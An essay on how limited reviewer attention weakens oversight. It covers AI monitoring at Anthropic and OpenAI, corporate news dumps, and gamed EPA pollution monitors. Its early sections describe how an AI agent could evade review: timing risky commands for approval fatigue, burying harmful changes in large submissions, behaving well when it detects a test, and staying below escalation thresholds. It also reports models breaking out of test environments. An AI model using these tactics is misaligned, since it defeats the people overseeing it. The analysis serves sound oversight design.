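# How timing and overload can weaken the oversight of AI, and which designs hold up

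## Why limited attention weakens oversight

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking how AI systems and the companies that develop them behave, and acting on the findings. An *overseer* is any person, body or program that does this work. Overseers check developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and increasingly AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, running code or changing files while a person watches only part of the time. No overseer can examine everything that arrives. The amount of careful checking an overseer can do in a given period is its *attention budget*. A developer or an agent could exploit this limit to escape notice, but more often the budget runs out without anyone having planned it.

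### The overseers and their budgets

Users are the most numerous overseers, and the most occupied with other things. Someone who hands a task to an agent still wants it done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person must also grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee where they might lead.

Reviewers inside the laboratories face more material than any staff could read. After learning that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those as an *automated reviewer*, a program (often an AI model) that checks items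 in place of a human or before one. Automatic checks can pass very few actions or cases to a human, a step called *escalation*. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations went to human reviewers. Many of those came from OpenAI's own staff, who were deliberately provoking the system. Scarce attention can also delay a developer's own work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until people could review them by hand.

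Outside evaluators work under contracts and deadlines. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is investigating the Claude break-ins under an eight-week agreement with Anthropic that the two can extend. Some evaluators now work inside a developer as *embedded assessors*, with nearly the same access as staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the European Union's AI regulator as short of resources and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited.

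That regulator, the AI Office of the European Commission, gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover. The unit that uses these powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission itself, in a reply to a member of parliament, reported more than 40 people in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the same few dozen people now have to read the answers as well.

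Journalists and independent commentators work mostly from what developers publish. The main document is the *system card*, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports. A patient reader can learn a lot from these documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on the text and a footnote of one such risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

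### Simon's argument

The idea that attention is the scarce resource comes from Herbert Simon's 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015) and somebody has to decide how to allocate the attention available.

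Simon also observed that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, who spends hours on what the sender may have produced in minutes. This point matters more for oversight than his famous phrase. An organization that overlooks it will choose the wrong remedy. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind during eventful periods. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister could keep up with the reading. A rule that requires developers to disclose more, but makes no provision for readers, repeats this mistake.

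Simon's remedy was to filter information before it reaches people. A new department or computer reduces an organization's load only if it takes in more information than it gives out. According to *Information and Attention*, Simon thought the crucial question was how much it could withhold from everyone else. It can store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or it can condense the material, as Anthropic's two-stage search does.

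The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke at the same session, thought Simon trusted lean systems too much. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch wanted organizations to tolerate some redundancy so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate important information. Deutsch also broke attention into a series of steps: noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from the result. On that view, an alert that nobody interprets or acts on is not yet oversight.

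Writers on AI agents have recently reached Simon's problem independently. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a question of which ones deserve scrutiny. The answer depends on rules for escalation, and whoever sets them has to weigh the delay and distraction of each interruption against the harm an agent might do if it continued alone.

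### Three openings

Simon was writing about organizations that overload themselves. An adversary who understands the same facts has three ways to use them.

**Choosing the moment.** Attention rises and falls, and the party under review often controls when information comes out. A developer can meet a duty to disclose by publishing a troubling test result when hardly anyone is reading, such as on the eve of a holiday or during a rival's launch. Releasing unwelcome information at such a time is called a *news dump*. Even a developer that isn't trying to avoid attention may decide when a regulator finds out. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the European parliamentarian Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog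 post. His complaint shows that OpenAI controlled the timing, but not that it timed the post to avoid scrutiny.

On a smaller scale, an agent could hold back a risky command until its user is rushing to meet a deadline or has just approved forty harmless ones. People tend to scrutinize requests less as they receive more of them, most of them harmless, a decline called *approval fatigue*. Simon's father had a rule that applies to all these tricks, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Waiting a day prevents the seller from choosing when the buyer decides.

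**Flooding** an overseer means submitting more material than the overseer can examine carefully, whether or not on purpose. A developer facing a demand for its test records could hand over all of them, with the damaging one deep in the pile, and truthfully call the disclosure complete. The economist Martin Shubik, another speaker in 1971, said in a passage Caulfield quotes that one can "easily swindle the unwary by supplying them with financial details and footnotes". An AI agent could bury one harmful line in a change to several hundred files, or ask so many questions that its user stops reading them.

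Agents can also overwhelm people without meaning to, just by working fast. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and notes that the load compounds as the number of agents grows. Reviewers come to trust the output, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge it. This decline can be well under way before any failure gets through.

A developer that knows when an inspection will happen can get its safeguards in order for that week and relax them afterwards. An AI agent that can tell a test from ordinary use can behave well during the test without knowing the schedule. If earlier runs have taught it which actions trigger escalation, it can also stay just below the threshold. Adding staff does little to help, because the extra hours are spent where the developer or agent has made sure there is nothing to find.

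### Telling intent from overload

A missed fault does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it to be missed, but the remedies differ. Penalties and surprise inspections can change the behavior of a party that chose to evade a check, but they don't help a reviewer who has too much material submitted in good faith. That reviewer needs filters, colleagues or a limit on submissions.

Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish deliberate timing or overload from coincidence. The first is that the party stood to gain from a poor check at that time. The second is that it could have picked a different date or a smaller volume. The third, and most telling, is that the pattern disappears when the motive does. For example, if a developer publishes its system cards late on Fridays whether the results are good or bad, the habit probably reflects its work schedule. If only the cards with bad results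 come out on Fridays, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. This comparison needs many releases, including some with good results, so a single suspicious date proves very little.

An AI agent's motive for writing long submissions is harder to establish than a company's. If training rewards an agent whenever its work passes review, and reviewers pass long submissions more readily, the agent may come to write long submissions without anything one could call a plan. But researchers can test the effect of review much more easily on an agent than on a company. They can give the agent the same task with and without a reviewer, or tell it that the reviewer's queue is short or long, and see whether the length changes. The result is informative only if the agent cannot tell that it is in an experiment.

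One recent failure looks like overload by this test. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 and found three break-ins. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for that scan because of the volume and its wish to disclose quickly. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic had some motive to find fewer incidents, but it widened the search and published the embarrassing result itself. It also found no attempt by the models to evade oversight. These are the company's findings about its own conduct, which is a reason to want METR's separate investigation.

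Even candid disclosure can add to what overseers have to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the developer's August 2026 report for disclosing more than it had to, and remarked that this meant another 186 pages to read, nearly all of them new.

### What volume does to the odds

Take an overseer with 50 hours a week for a kind of submission that needs one hour of careful review. The *audit rate* is the share of items that the overseer examines in depth. With 200 submissions a week it is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. With 2,000 it is 2.5 percent. Careful review is not perfect either, so say that it finds 80 percent of the faults in whatever it covers. If the overseer picks items at random, the chance of catching a given fault is

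chance of catching = detection rate × (hours available ÷ (hours per review × number of submissions)).

That comes to 20 percent (0.8 × 0.25) in the lighter week and 2 percent in the heavier one. The last two rows of the table are based on an assumed fault rate of one submission in ten.

| | 200 submissions | 2,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 25% | 2.5% |
| Chance of catching a given fault | 20% | 2% |
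| Time per item if the overseer looks at everything | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Faults caught in the week | 4 | 4 |
| Faults missed in the week | 16 | 196 |

The overseer catches four faults in each week, so a count of the faults it finds would not show that twelve times as many got through in the flooded week. The effort is also lopsided, as Simon described. A flooder using a program to write the 1,800 extra submissions might produce them in an afternoon, but the overseer would need 36 weeks to review them carefully.

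Spreading the 50 hours over everything may or may not help, depending on how long faults take to find. If most faults show up in the first few minutes, spending 15 minutes on each of 200 items will catch more than spending an hour on each of 50. But if finding a fault means running the code or reading to the end, a minute and a half per item will catch nothing. Someone who hides a fault on purpose will prefer one that takes a long time to find, so quick looks at everything work better against honest mistakes than against sabotage.

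The other two openings act on the same formula. In a holiday week with 10 working hours instead of 50, the chance of catching a fault among 200 submissions drops from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the developer can predict which quarter of the submissions the overseer will open, they can hide a fault in the other three quarters without being caught, whatever the audit rate. With random selection, the developer can't know which submissions will go unchecked, and even a low audit rate can deter them from hiding faults if the penalty is heavy enough.

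An automated reviewer changes the numbers most. Suppose a program ranks the 2,000 submissions and sends the 50 most suspicious to the human. If faults are rare and those 50 include nine in ten of the faulty submissions, the chance of catching a given fault rises from 2 percent to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, for the same 50 hours. If one submission in ten is faulty, the gain is smaller, because 200 faulty submissions cannot fit into 50 places. The human also never sees a fault that the program ranks as harmless, which is Deutsch's bottleneck. An overseer can guard against this by spending a few of the 50 hours on a random sample of the submissions the program passed over.

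## Bad news released when few people are watching

Press officers have long assumed that bad news does less harm at some times than at others. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) quotes the advice of David Gergen, an aide to President Ronald Reagan, for news you would rather nobody noticed: "put it out Friday afternoon at 4pm". On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in the British government, sent her superiors a memo recommending that they release "anything we want to bury" that day. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) cites this line as the notorious example.

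These remarks show that some people plan news dumps, but not how common the practice is or whether it works. The best data on both questions come from company earnings announcements. Companies listed on US stock markets announce their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Researchers measure how bad the news was by subtracting the forecast from the reported figure, and they call the difference the earnings surprise.

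### Earnings on Fridays

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, collected US earnings announcements from 1984 to 2006. They ran their tests on the 143,583 announcements from 1995 onward, because earlier recorded dates were often off by a day, which could put a Friday announcement on the wrong weekday.

They reason that if some investors are already thinking about the weekend, fewer will trade on Friday's news at once, and the rest will catch up later. If the price reacts weakly at first but keeps moving in the same direction for weeks, the news did matter and part of the market missed it. A weak first reaction alone could also mean that the news was unimportant.

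DellaVigna and Pollet found that the immediate response, up to the close of trading on the day after the announcement, was 15 percent weaker for Friday announcements, while the delayed response, over roughly the next 15 weeks, was 70 percent stronger. In their simplest comparison, shares of the companies with the best surprises initially beat those of the companies with the worst by 5.7 percentage points after Friday announcements and by 6.6 points after announcements on other weekdays. The gap then widened by another 9.8 points after Friday announcements, but by 5.1 points after the others. About 60 percent of the total response to Friday news came late, compared with 40 percent on other days. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8 percent lower.

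A manager who cares about the share price over the next few days would then benefit from saving bad news for a Friday, and managers seemed to do so. In *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, the working paper behind the article, DellaVigna and Pollet reported that Friday announcements were 45 percent more likely to contain a negative surprise.

Two findings fit the distraction explanation less well. The weaker first reaction came mostly from companies with good news, although the extra movement later was largest after the worst surprises. The total response was also somewhat larger on Fridays, whereas distraction should only have delayed it. This suggests that companies reporting on Fridays may differ from the others. Fewer than 6 percent of announcements fell on a Friday, and the companies making them were smaller on average.

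### Measuring attention directly

Share prices measure attention only indirectly, because many things affect how a share responds to news and much of the trading is done by computers, which weekends don't distract. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) looked instead at what people did after an announcement. They counted news articles, timed how quickly analysts revised their forecasts, and tracked Google searches for the company and downloads of its filing from EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their sample covered more than 120,000 announcements from 2000 to 2011, and they compared each company with itself at other times.

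| | After trading hours | Busiest days (against slowest) | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | no clear difference |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | 7% slower | 4% slower | no clear difference |
| Downloads of the filing | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | more |
| Google searches | no clear difference | 2% fewer | no clear difference |
| Earnings surprise, in percent of the share price | 0.07 points worse | 0.10 points worse | 0.19 points worse |

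The average surprise in the sample was minus 0.1 percent of the share price, so the differences in the last row are large. Companies released worse news after hours and on days when many others were reporting, and fewer people looked at it at those times. They released their worst news on Fridays, when attention was no lower than on other days. According to deHaan and colleagues, managers most likely believe, wrongly, that fewer people pay attention on Fridays, though they may have another reason for choosing them.

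Investors also seem to have learned to treat a Friday report as a warning. When a company announced that it would report on a Friday, its shares fell by about 0.28 percent in the three days around the announcement, before anyone outside had seen the results. Simmons (2014), in an account of the research titled *Ed deHaan*, describes how the discount-voucher company Groupon filed a revised and larger loss after the market closed on Friday, 30 March 2012. The news spread within minutes, and the shares lost 9 percent within an hour.

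Companies can also reduce attention by giving short notice of an announcement. For about 55,000 announcements, deHaan and colleagues knew when the company had set the date. When notice was shorter, the news tended to be worse, analysts made revisions more slowly and there were fewer downloads. There was no clear drop in articles or searches.

A company that changes when it reports in order to hide bad news doesn't stand out, because companies often change when they report. In any given year, 82 percent reported on a different weekday at least once, mostly for routine reasons such as an executive's schedule. DeHaan told Simmons that these harmless changes give the strategic ones their "camouflage".

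The best evidence that the timing is deliberate is that companies with good news moved in the opposite direction, from quiet slots to ones with more attention. Scheduling conflicts would not depend on whether profits beat the forecast. But this finding is about thousands of companies, and deHaan told Simmons that nobody can know what a particular firm intended.

### Which companies choose Fridays

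Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes a test that he devised with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin. They compared companies that had announced something on a Friday at least once with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. The companies that sometimes used Fridays got a weaker reaction on each of those days. If weekend distraction explained the weaker reaction to Friday news, the two groups should have got the same reaction on the other days.

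The earlier comparison had therefore mixed two kinds of company. When the three economists looked only at companies that sometimes announced on Fridays, the reaction was no different on Fridays than on other days. This held for earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. But Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, say the correction removed the Friday effect in the US for everything except earnings, which leaves some doubt about earnings, the case that matters most here. Still, deHaan and colleagues had used a different method and found no drop in attention to Friday earnings.

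A second paper by Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), combined the weekday with the time of day. It found the worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and argued that only announcements made then show managers acting opportunistically. These announcements came later in the evening than those on other days. The companies were less likely to hold a conference call, where analysts could have asked questions, and more likely to go through a major restructuring afterwards. Insiders also traded in the direction of the news. This is stronger evidence of intent than the timing alone, because a busy schedule doesn't explain why insiders would trade or a company would skip its call.

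It is less clear whether the Friday-evening slot works. The slow price movement after these announcements was the largest of any slot, which looks like neglect by investors. But according to Johnsen (2017), the companies that announce then are smaller and have fewer analysts and institutional investors, so their news might spread slowly on any evening. Michaely reported in a seminar abstract published by the Tinbergen Institute that the same companies got a similar response to announcements on other evenings.

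Economists also disagree about whether firms release more bad news on ordinary evenings. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2011), in an earlier draft of *Corporate Governance and the Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found no higher share of bad news outside trading hours, and suggested that firms may report then to give investors time to absorb it. The way the EDGAR database releases filings may explain part of the disagreement. Filings accepted by 5:30 pm appear almost at once, while later ones, about 270 on an average day, appear together at 6:00 the next morning. Filings made "after hours" can therefore leave investors plenty of time to read them or very little.

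*Timing Complex News to Target Attention* (Cuñat and Groen-Xu, 2023) compares filings on either side of that cutoff, using the reports that US companies must file within four business days of an unexpected event. A filing just before 5:30 pm got 19 more downloads in its first 24 hours than one just after. The filings before the cutoff were also about 1,000 words longer, covered more subjects and were harder to read. This suggests that many companies want readers to have time for complicated news rather than to miss it, at least when it isn't clearly bad for the managers. A regulator who treated every filing at an unusual hour as evidence of concealment would therefore wrongly accuse many companies.

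Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023) read the recent literature as showing that Friday and time-of-day effects fade once researchers control for firm characteristics. This seems right for attention on Fridays but is too sweeping for the choice of date, because deHaan and colleagues compared each company with itself and still found worse news on Fridays and after hours. The evidence is strongest for busy days, which are therefore a greater concern for overseers than Fridays. On busy days the news is worse and there are fewer articles and downloads. Earlier research by Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh also found that prices respond more slowly on those days.

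### Timing in politics

Governments have more to gain from hiding an action than most companies do from hiding a quarterly loss, and they often have more freedom to choose the day. Two studies tested whether governments use that freedom. Both use a daily measure called *news pressure*, the number of minutes that the evening news on the main US television networks spends on its top three stories, excluding any about the action under study. A bulletin lasts only 30 minutes, so longer top stories leave less time for other news.

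Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, applied this idea to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between September 2000 and November 2011, using daily records of deadly attacks by both sides. They also had some evidence of motive. In 2002 the Israeli army's incoming chief of staff had explained that the army flew helicopter operations after dark partly because they were harder to photograph.

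A war in the region could cause both attacks and busy news, so a correlation between the two would not prove much. Durante and Zhuravskaya therefore listed events that were scheduled in advance and unrelated to the Middle East, such as US general elections, presidential inaugurations, major primaries and the football World Cup. They left out the State of the Union address because presidents often use it to discuss foreign policy. In Zhuravskaya's summary, Israel carried out a deadly attack on 53.2 percent of the days before such events and on 38.7 percent of other days. With controls for the season and for recent Palestinian attacks, the difference was 11 percentage points.

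They then looked for the pattern in cases where deliberate timing should not produce it. Israeli attacks did not become more frequent on days when the news was full of natural disasters and accidents in the US, which nobody could plan around. Targeted killings of militant leaders, which the army carries out whenever it gets the chance, showed no link with the news. Attacks with light weapons, which are less likely to kill civilians and so to bring bad publicity, showed no link either. Palestinian attacks did not follow the US news, but it is less clear that the groups behind them wanted less coverage.

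The timing of the attacks correlated with the next day's news rather than the same day's. To find out why, Durante and Zhuravskaya had analysts code 755 television reports on the conflict. Reports on the day of an attack and on the day after were equally likely to give the number of victims, but the later ones were much more likely to include funerals, victims' life stories and interviews with relatives. Avoiding coverage on the second day would therefore limit the damage to public opinion more than avoiding it on the first. The study had too little data to show whether the news only shifted attacks from one day to another or also changed how many there were.

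Djourelova and Durante studied the same question for US presidents and executive orders, which direct the government without a vote in Congress and which a president can sign on any day. In a sample covering 1,647 orders from 1979 to 2016, five extra minutes of news pressure on the following day was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the chance that the president signed an order, from a base of about 10 percent.

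The link appeared only when the other party controlled Congress and so had reason to attack the order. It was strongest for subjects on which the president and Congress had recently disagreed, and absent for routine orders on government operations. As in the Israeli case, the link held only for news that could be foreseen. Signings did not rise when earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings dominated the news.

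The stakes of a single order were small. Only about 1.4 percent of orders reached the evening news on the day of signing or the day after. When coverage appeared under a hostile Congress, the share of Americans who disapproved of the president was about 0.7 points higher, though this is only a correlation. But a president gives up almost nothing by delaying a signature by a day. DeHaan made the same point to Simmons about earnings, saying that moving the date is so easy that a manager may try it even with little hope of success.

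Neither study can show that any particular attack or order was a news dump. But both are better evidence of intent than the research on earnings, because they could distinguish between news that officials expected and news that they did not. The pattern disappeared whenever the motive or the freedom to choose was missing.

### Fixing the date in advance

Most of the companies that deHaan and colleagues studied could choose their announcement date after seeing their results. A typical company has draft accounts within about five days of the end of the quarter. 88 percent of announcement dates were set after the quarter had ended, and the median company chose its date two weeks before the announcement. The obvious remedy is to set the date before anyone knows whether the news is good.

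Government statisticians have announced their release dates in advance for decades. In the United States, a 1985 Office of Management and Budget directive requires agencies to publish the year's release dates for the main economic indicators in advance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its monthly jobs report at 8:30 a.m., usually on the first Friday of the month. The report is among the most closely watched in the world, which is a further reason to doubt that a Friday release in itself makes people look away. The 2018 edition of Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics asks statisticians to publish a 12-month release calendar, give the exact date at least four weeks ahead where practicable, and release the figures at 9:30 a.m. on a weekday.

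Under such rules an agency can't wait for a distracting event or release a poor figure at short notice. Hardly anyone notices when a company moves its earnings report from Tuesday to Friday, but a late official figure is conspicuous. Because of the US government shutdown of 2025, the September jobs report came out on 20 November instead of 3 October, and everyone who used it knew that it was late and why. An unexplained delay would attract the attention that someone hiding a bad number wants to avoid.

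Australia has tried a different approach, requiring companies to disclose information that could move their share price as soon as they have it. Chapple and colleagues found no sign that investors there neglect Friday news, and they credit the disclosure rule. If American investors don't neglect Friday news either, there may have been little neglect for the rule to correct. The rule still has an advantage over a calendar when news doesn't arrive on a regular cycle. A calendar does little for accidents, takeovers or new AI models, whose developers mostly choose their own release dates.

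A calendar also binds only the body that publishes it, and others can use it to time their own news. A minister can make an awkward announcement on the morning of the jobs report, and both political studies suggest that officials favor this kind of foreseeable event. Early access to the figures makes such timing easier, because a government that sees a bad number the day before publication can arrange for other news to come out with it. The UK's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers this access in 2017.

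Fixed reporting dates can also fall close together. Earnings announcements peak in the same weeks every year, and deHaan and colleagues could predict the busy days closely from the calendar alone. If a regulator told every company to report on the same morning, no company could choose a crowded day, but every report would still come out on one. Someone has to spread the dates out, ideally according to how much readers can get through.

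Most importantly, a rule about dates does not control what the document contains. A statistics office that always publishes at 9:30 can still put a large revision in a footnote on page 40. A company can report on its usual Tuesday, lead with the one product that sold well, and hold no conference call. To prevent this, the rules also have to cover the contents, for instance by requiring a short summary with the same figures in the same order every time and a list of changes since the last release.

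## Air-quality monitors that ran on a published schedule

A published inspection calendar helps the inspected party time its behavior by showing which days matter, whereas a release calendar stops a company or government from choosing when to publish bad news. For more than twenty years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the schedule for its air-pollution monitors. Satellites measured the same air every day, so researchers could later check pollution on the days when the monitors were off.

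The monitors measured particulate matter, the fine particles that come from sources such as smoke and exhaust. The traditional method draws air through a filter for a day, then a technician collects the filter and a laboratory weighs it. This is expensive, so the EPA allowed many sites to sample only one day in six. A six-day cycle is good for statistics because it reaches every day of the week in turn, while a seven-day cycle would always fall on the same one. At the end of each year, the EPA posted the next year's sampling days on its website so that state and local technicians would know when to visit, but any factory manager could read them too.

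### A six-day cycle in the air

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, treated the monitoring calendar as a *natural experiment*, a situation in which outside circumstances sort cases almost as well as random assignment would. Comparing inspected days with uninspected ones is usually misleading, because inspectors often come in response to a leak or a complaint. But the EPA had fixed these monitoring days up to a year ahead. Traffic, weather and factory shifts follow daily, weekly or seasonal patterns, and there is no obvious reason for any of them to change every sixth day. If air quality changes on that cycle, the monitoring schedule is the likely cause.

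To see the air on unmonitored days, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over the United States at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much the particles in the air dim the sunlight. The reading covers the whole column of air above a square of 10 by 10 kilometers, so it differs somewhat from what a filter on a rooftop would collect, but the two are strongly correlated. The main sample had 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The calculation was simple:

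log of haze at a site on a given day = β × (1 if the monitor is off, 0 if it is on) + adjustments for site, season, weekday and weather + error.

The number β is roughly the percentage by which pollution on unmonitored days exceeds pollution on monitored days. Zou estimated it at 1.6 percent, with or without the adjustments, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, which was monitored.

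The average gap of 1.6 percent could still be a quirk of the data, so Zou checked whether it also appeared in places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule.

| Sites and periods | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| One-in-six-day sites, all periods | 1.6% |
| One-in-six-day sites, after a month above the annual limit | over 7% |
| One-in-six-day sites, when recent pollution was far below the limit | none |
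| One-in-three-day sites | under 0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Daily sites | none |
| Sites that later closed, while still running | 2.1% |
| The same sites after closing | none |
| Toxic-pollutant sites on a similar schedule but with no legal limit | none |

The sampling calendar applied to the whole country, so Zou knew which days a closed monitor would have sampled. After 490 monitors closed, pollution rose on those days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on sampling days without making up for it later in the week. The schedule therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, and it caused the official record to understate overall pollution.

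That can determine whether a county near the limit appears to comply. During the study, the annual limit for the finest particles was an average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. Suppose a county records an average of 14.5 on its sampling days, and pollution is 7 percent higher on the other five days of every six-day cycle. Its true average is 14.5 × (1 + 0.07 × 5/6), or about 15.3, so the county exceeds the limit even though its recorded average is below it.

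### Counties, factories and public warnings

It is harder to say who was doing this. The EPA uses these monitors to judge whole counties, and checks individual factories in other ways. When a county fails, the state must write a cleanup plan, existing plants face stricter rules, and new plants must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs. The EPA can also block highway funding. A factory that slows down on a sampling day bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other polluter in the county, so where there are many factories, each would do better to let the others slow down.

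Zou said in a podcast interview with Resources that the study measures the air over an area and does not observe companies directly. But the gap was largest when the previous month's readings had been high, which hints that state and local governments were involved. Their agencies run the monitors and have ready access to those readings, while factories usually don't. These governments also suffer when a county fails.

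These agencies can influence pollution by issuing public warnings, often called Action Days, that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They base the warnings on forecasts but have some discretion. Zou examined records of 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that a warning was 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. Monitoring cycles that included a warning had a pollution gap of 5 to 7 percent. There is no health reason to start more warnings on monitored days, because bad air is just as harmful on unmonitored ones.

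Warnings can't explain the whole gap. Agencies issued them on only about 1 percent of days, and Zou estimates that the schedule affected about 100 warnings. Some factories probably contributed too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60 percent of capacity and can move work from one day to another. Power plants, which often run around the clock, are much less able to do this. Industry representatives have told the EPA that adjusting production to the monitoring calendar wouldn't be worth the money.

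There is strong evidence that the timing was deliberate, because the gap disappears where there was no motive for it. There is also good evidence that some local governments took part. The evidence about factories is only circumstantial, and none of it would justify penalizing a particular factory.

### Monitors that go offline

An agency that runs its own monitors can act more directly, by switching one off when it expects bad air. A monitor typically has to deliver only 75 percent of its required samples each quarter. The EPA generally ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was the same as on the other days.

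*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a suspicious case. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey in political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse had stopped three days before the closure, and it recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed faulty equipment.

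The three economists could not determine what happened that week, so they examined the monitor's whole record. They used the city's pollution alerts to identify days when officials expected bad air. The monitor normally delivered data on 88 percent of days, but the rate was almost 29 percentage points lower on the day of an alert and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the drop, they assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. For the week around an alert, only 1.4 percent of the trials produced a difference as large as the real one.

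The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day. It flagged 11.7 percent of them, compared with the about 5 percent expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts, a pattern absent from the unflagged monitors. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. In Phoenix, one of those areas, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that had failed the federal standards were also more likely to be flagged.

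EPA officials who saw the results suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that this maintenance had caused the monitors to miss the peaks. Bad weather could also cause gaps, but models that used weather data could not predict when readings would be missing. A particular monitor may still have been off for an innocent reason, but any monitor that is off on the most polluted days will understate pollution.

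### The Inspector General's report

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined both problems in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025). Using modeled pollution data for 2014 to 2020, it found that pollution was about 9 percent higher when sites that sampled every third day were offline, and about 4 percent higher when daily sites were offline. The results for sites that sampled every sixth day were inconclusive.

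These figures only partly match those of Zou, who found the gap at one-in-six-day sites and almost none at the other two kinds. They are also less reliable. The Inspector General's staff did not adjust for season, weather or differences between sites, and did not exclude wildfires, as the report acknowledges. The model they used also drew partly on readings from ground monitors. Those readings are missing when a monitor is off, which could create a gap by itself. Zou chose the least processed satellite data to avoid such problems.

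The report's comparison of individual sites is more persuasive. Of 423 sites that ran intermittently, 151 (35.7 percent) had significantly worse air when they were offline, and only 17 when they were running. Among 609 sites that ran daily, the numbers were 22 and 24, so there was no general pattern. Correcting for the gap would push 31 sites over the current annual limit of 9 micrograms. The report says its results do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

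The report also describes how the EPA receives far more data than it can review. When a monitor misses a sample, the local agency should enter one of 143 codes to give the reason. During a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The Inspector General estimates that the agency submits 446,004 entries for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers, so the staff reviewed fewer than one in 20,000. The monitors' ordinary output was enough to overload the EPA, without anyone flooding it on purpose. An agency that used the codes to hide a bad day would have run little risk of being caught, although the Inspector General found no improper use of them.

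### Removing the gaps

**Measuring every day** is the most obvious remedy, and cost was the main argument against it. According to 1993 EPA figures that Zou cites, a filter site cost about $21,000 a year to run when sampling every sixth day and $41,000 when sampling daily. Automated monitors need no technician to collect each sample, and as of January 2025 they cost an average of $22,456 a year, against $41,151 for a filter-based monitor, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. Sites that sample intermittently fell from 58 percent of the fine-particle network in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023.

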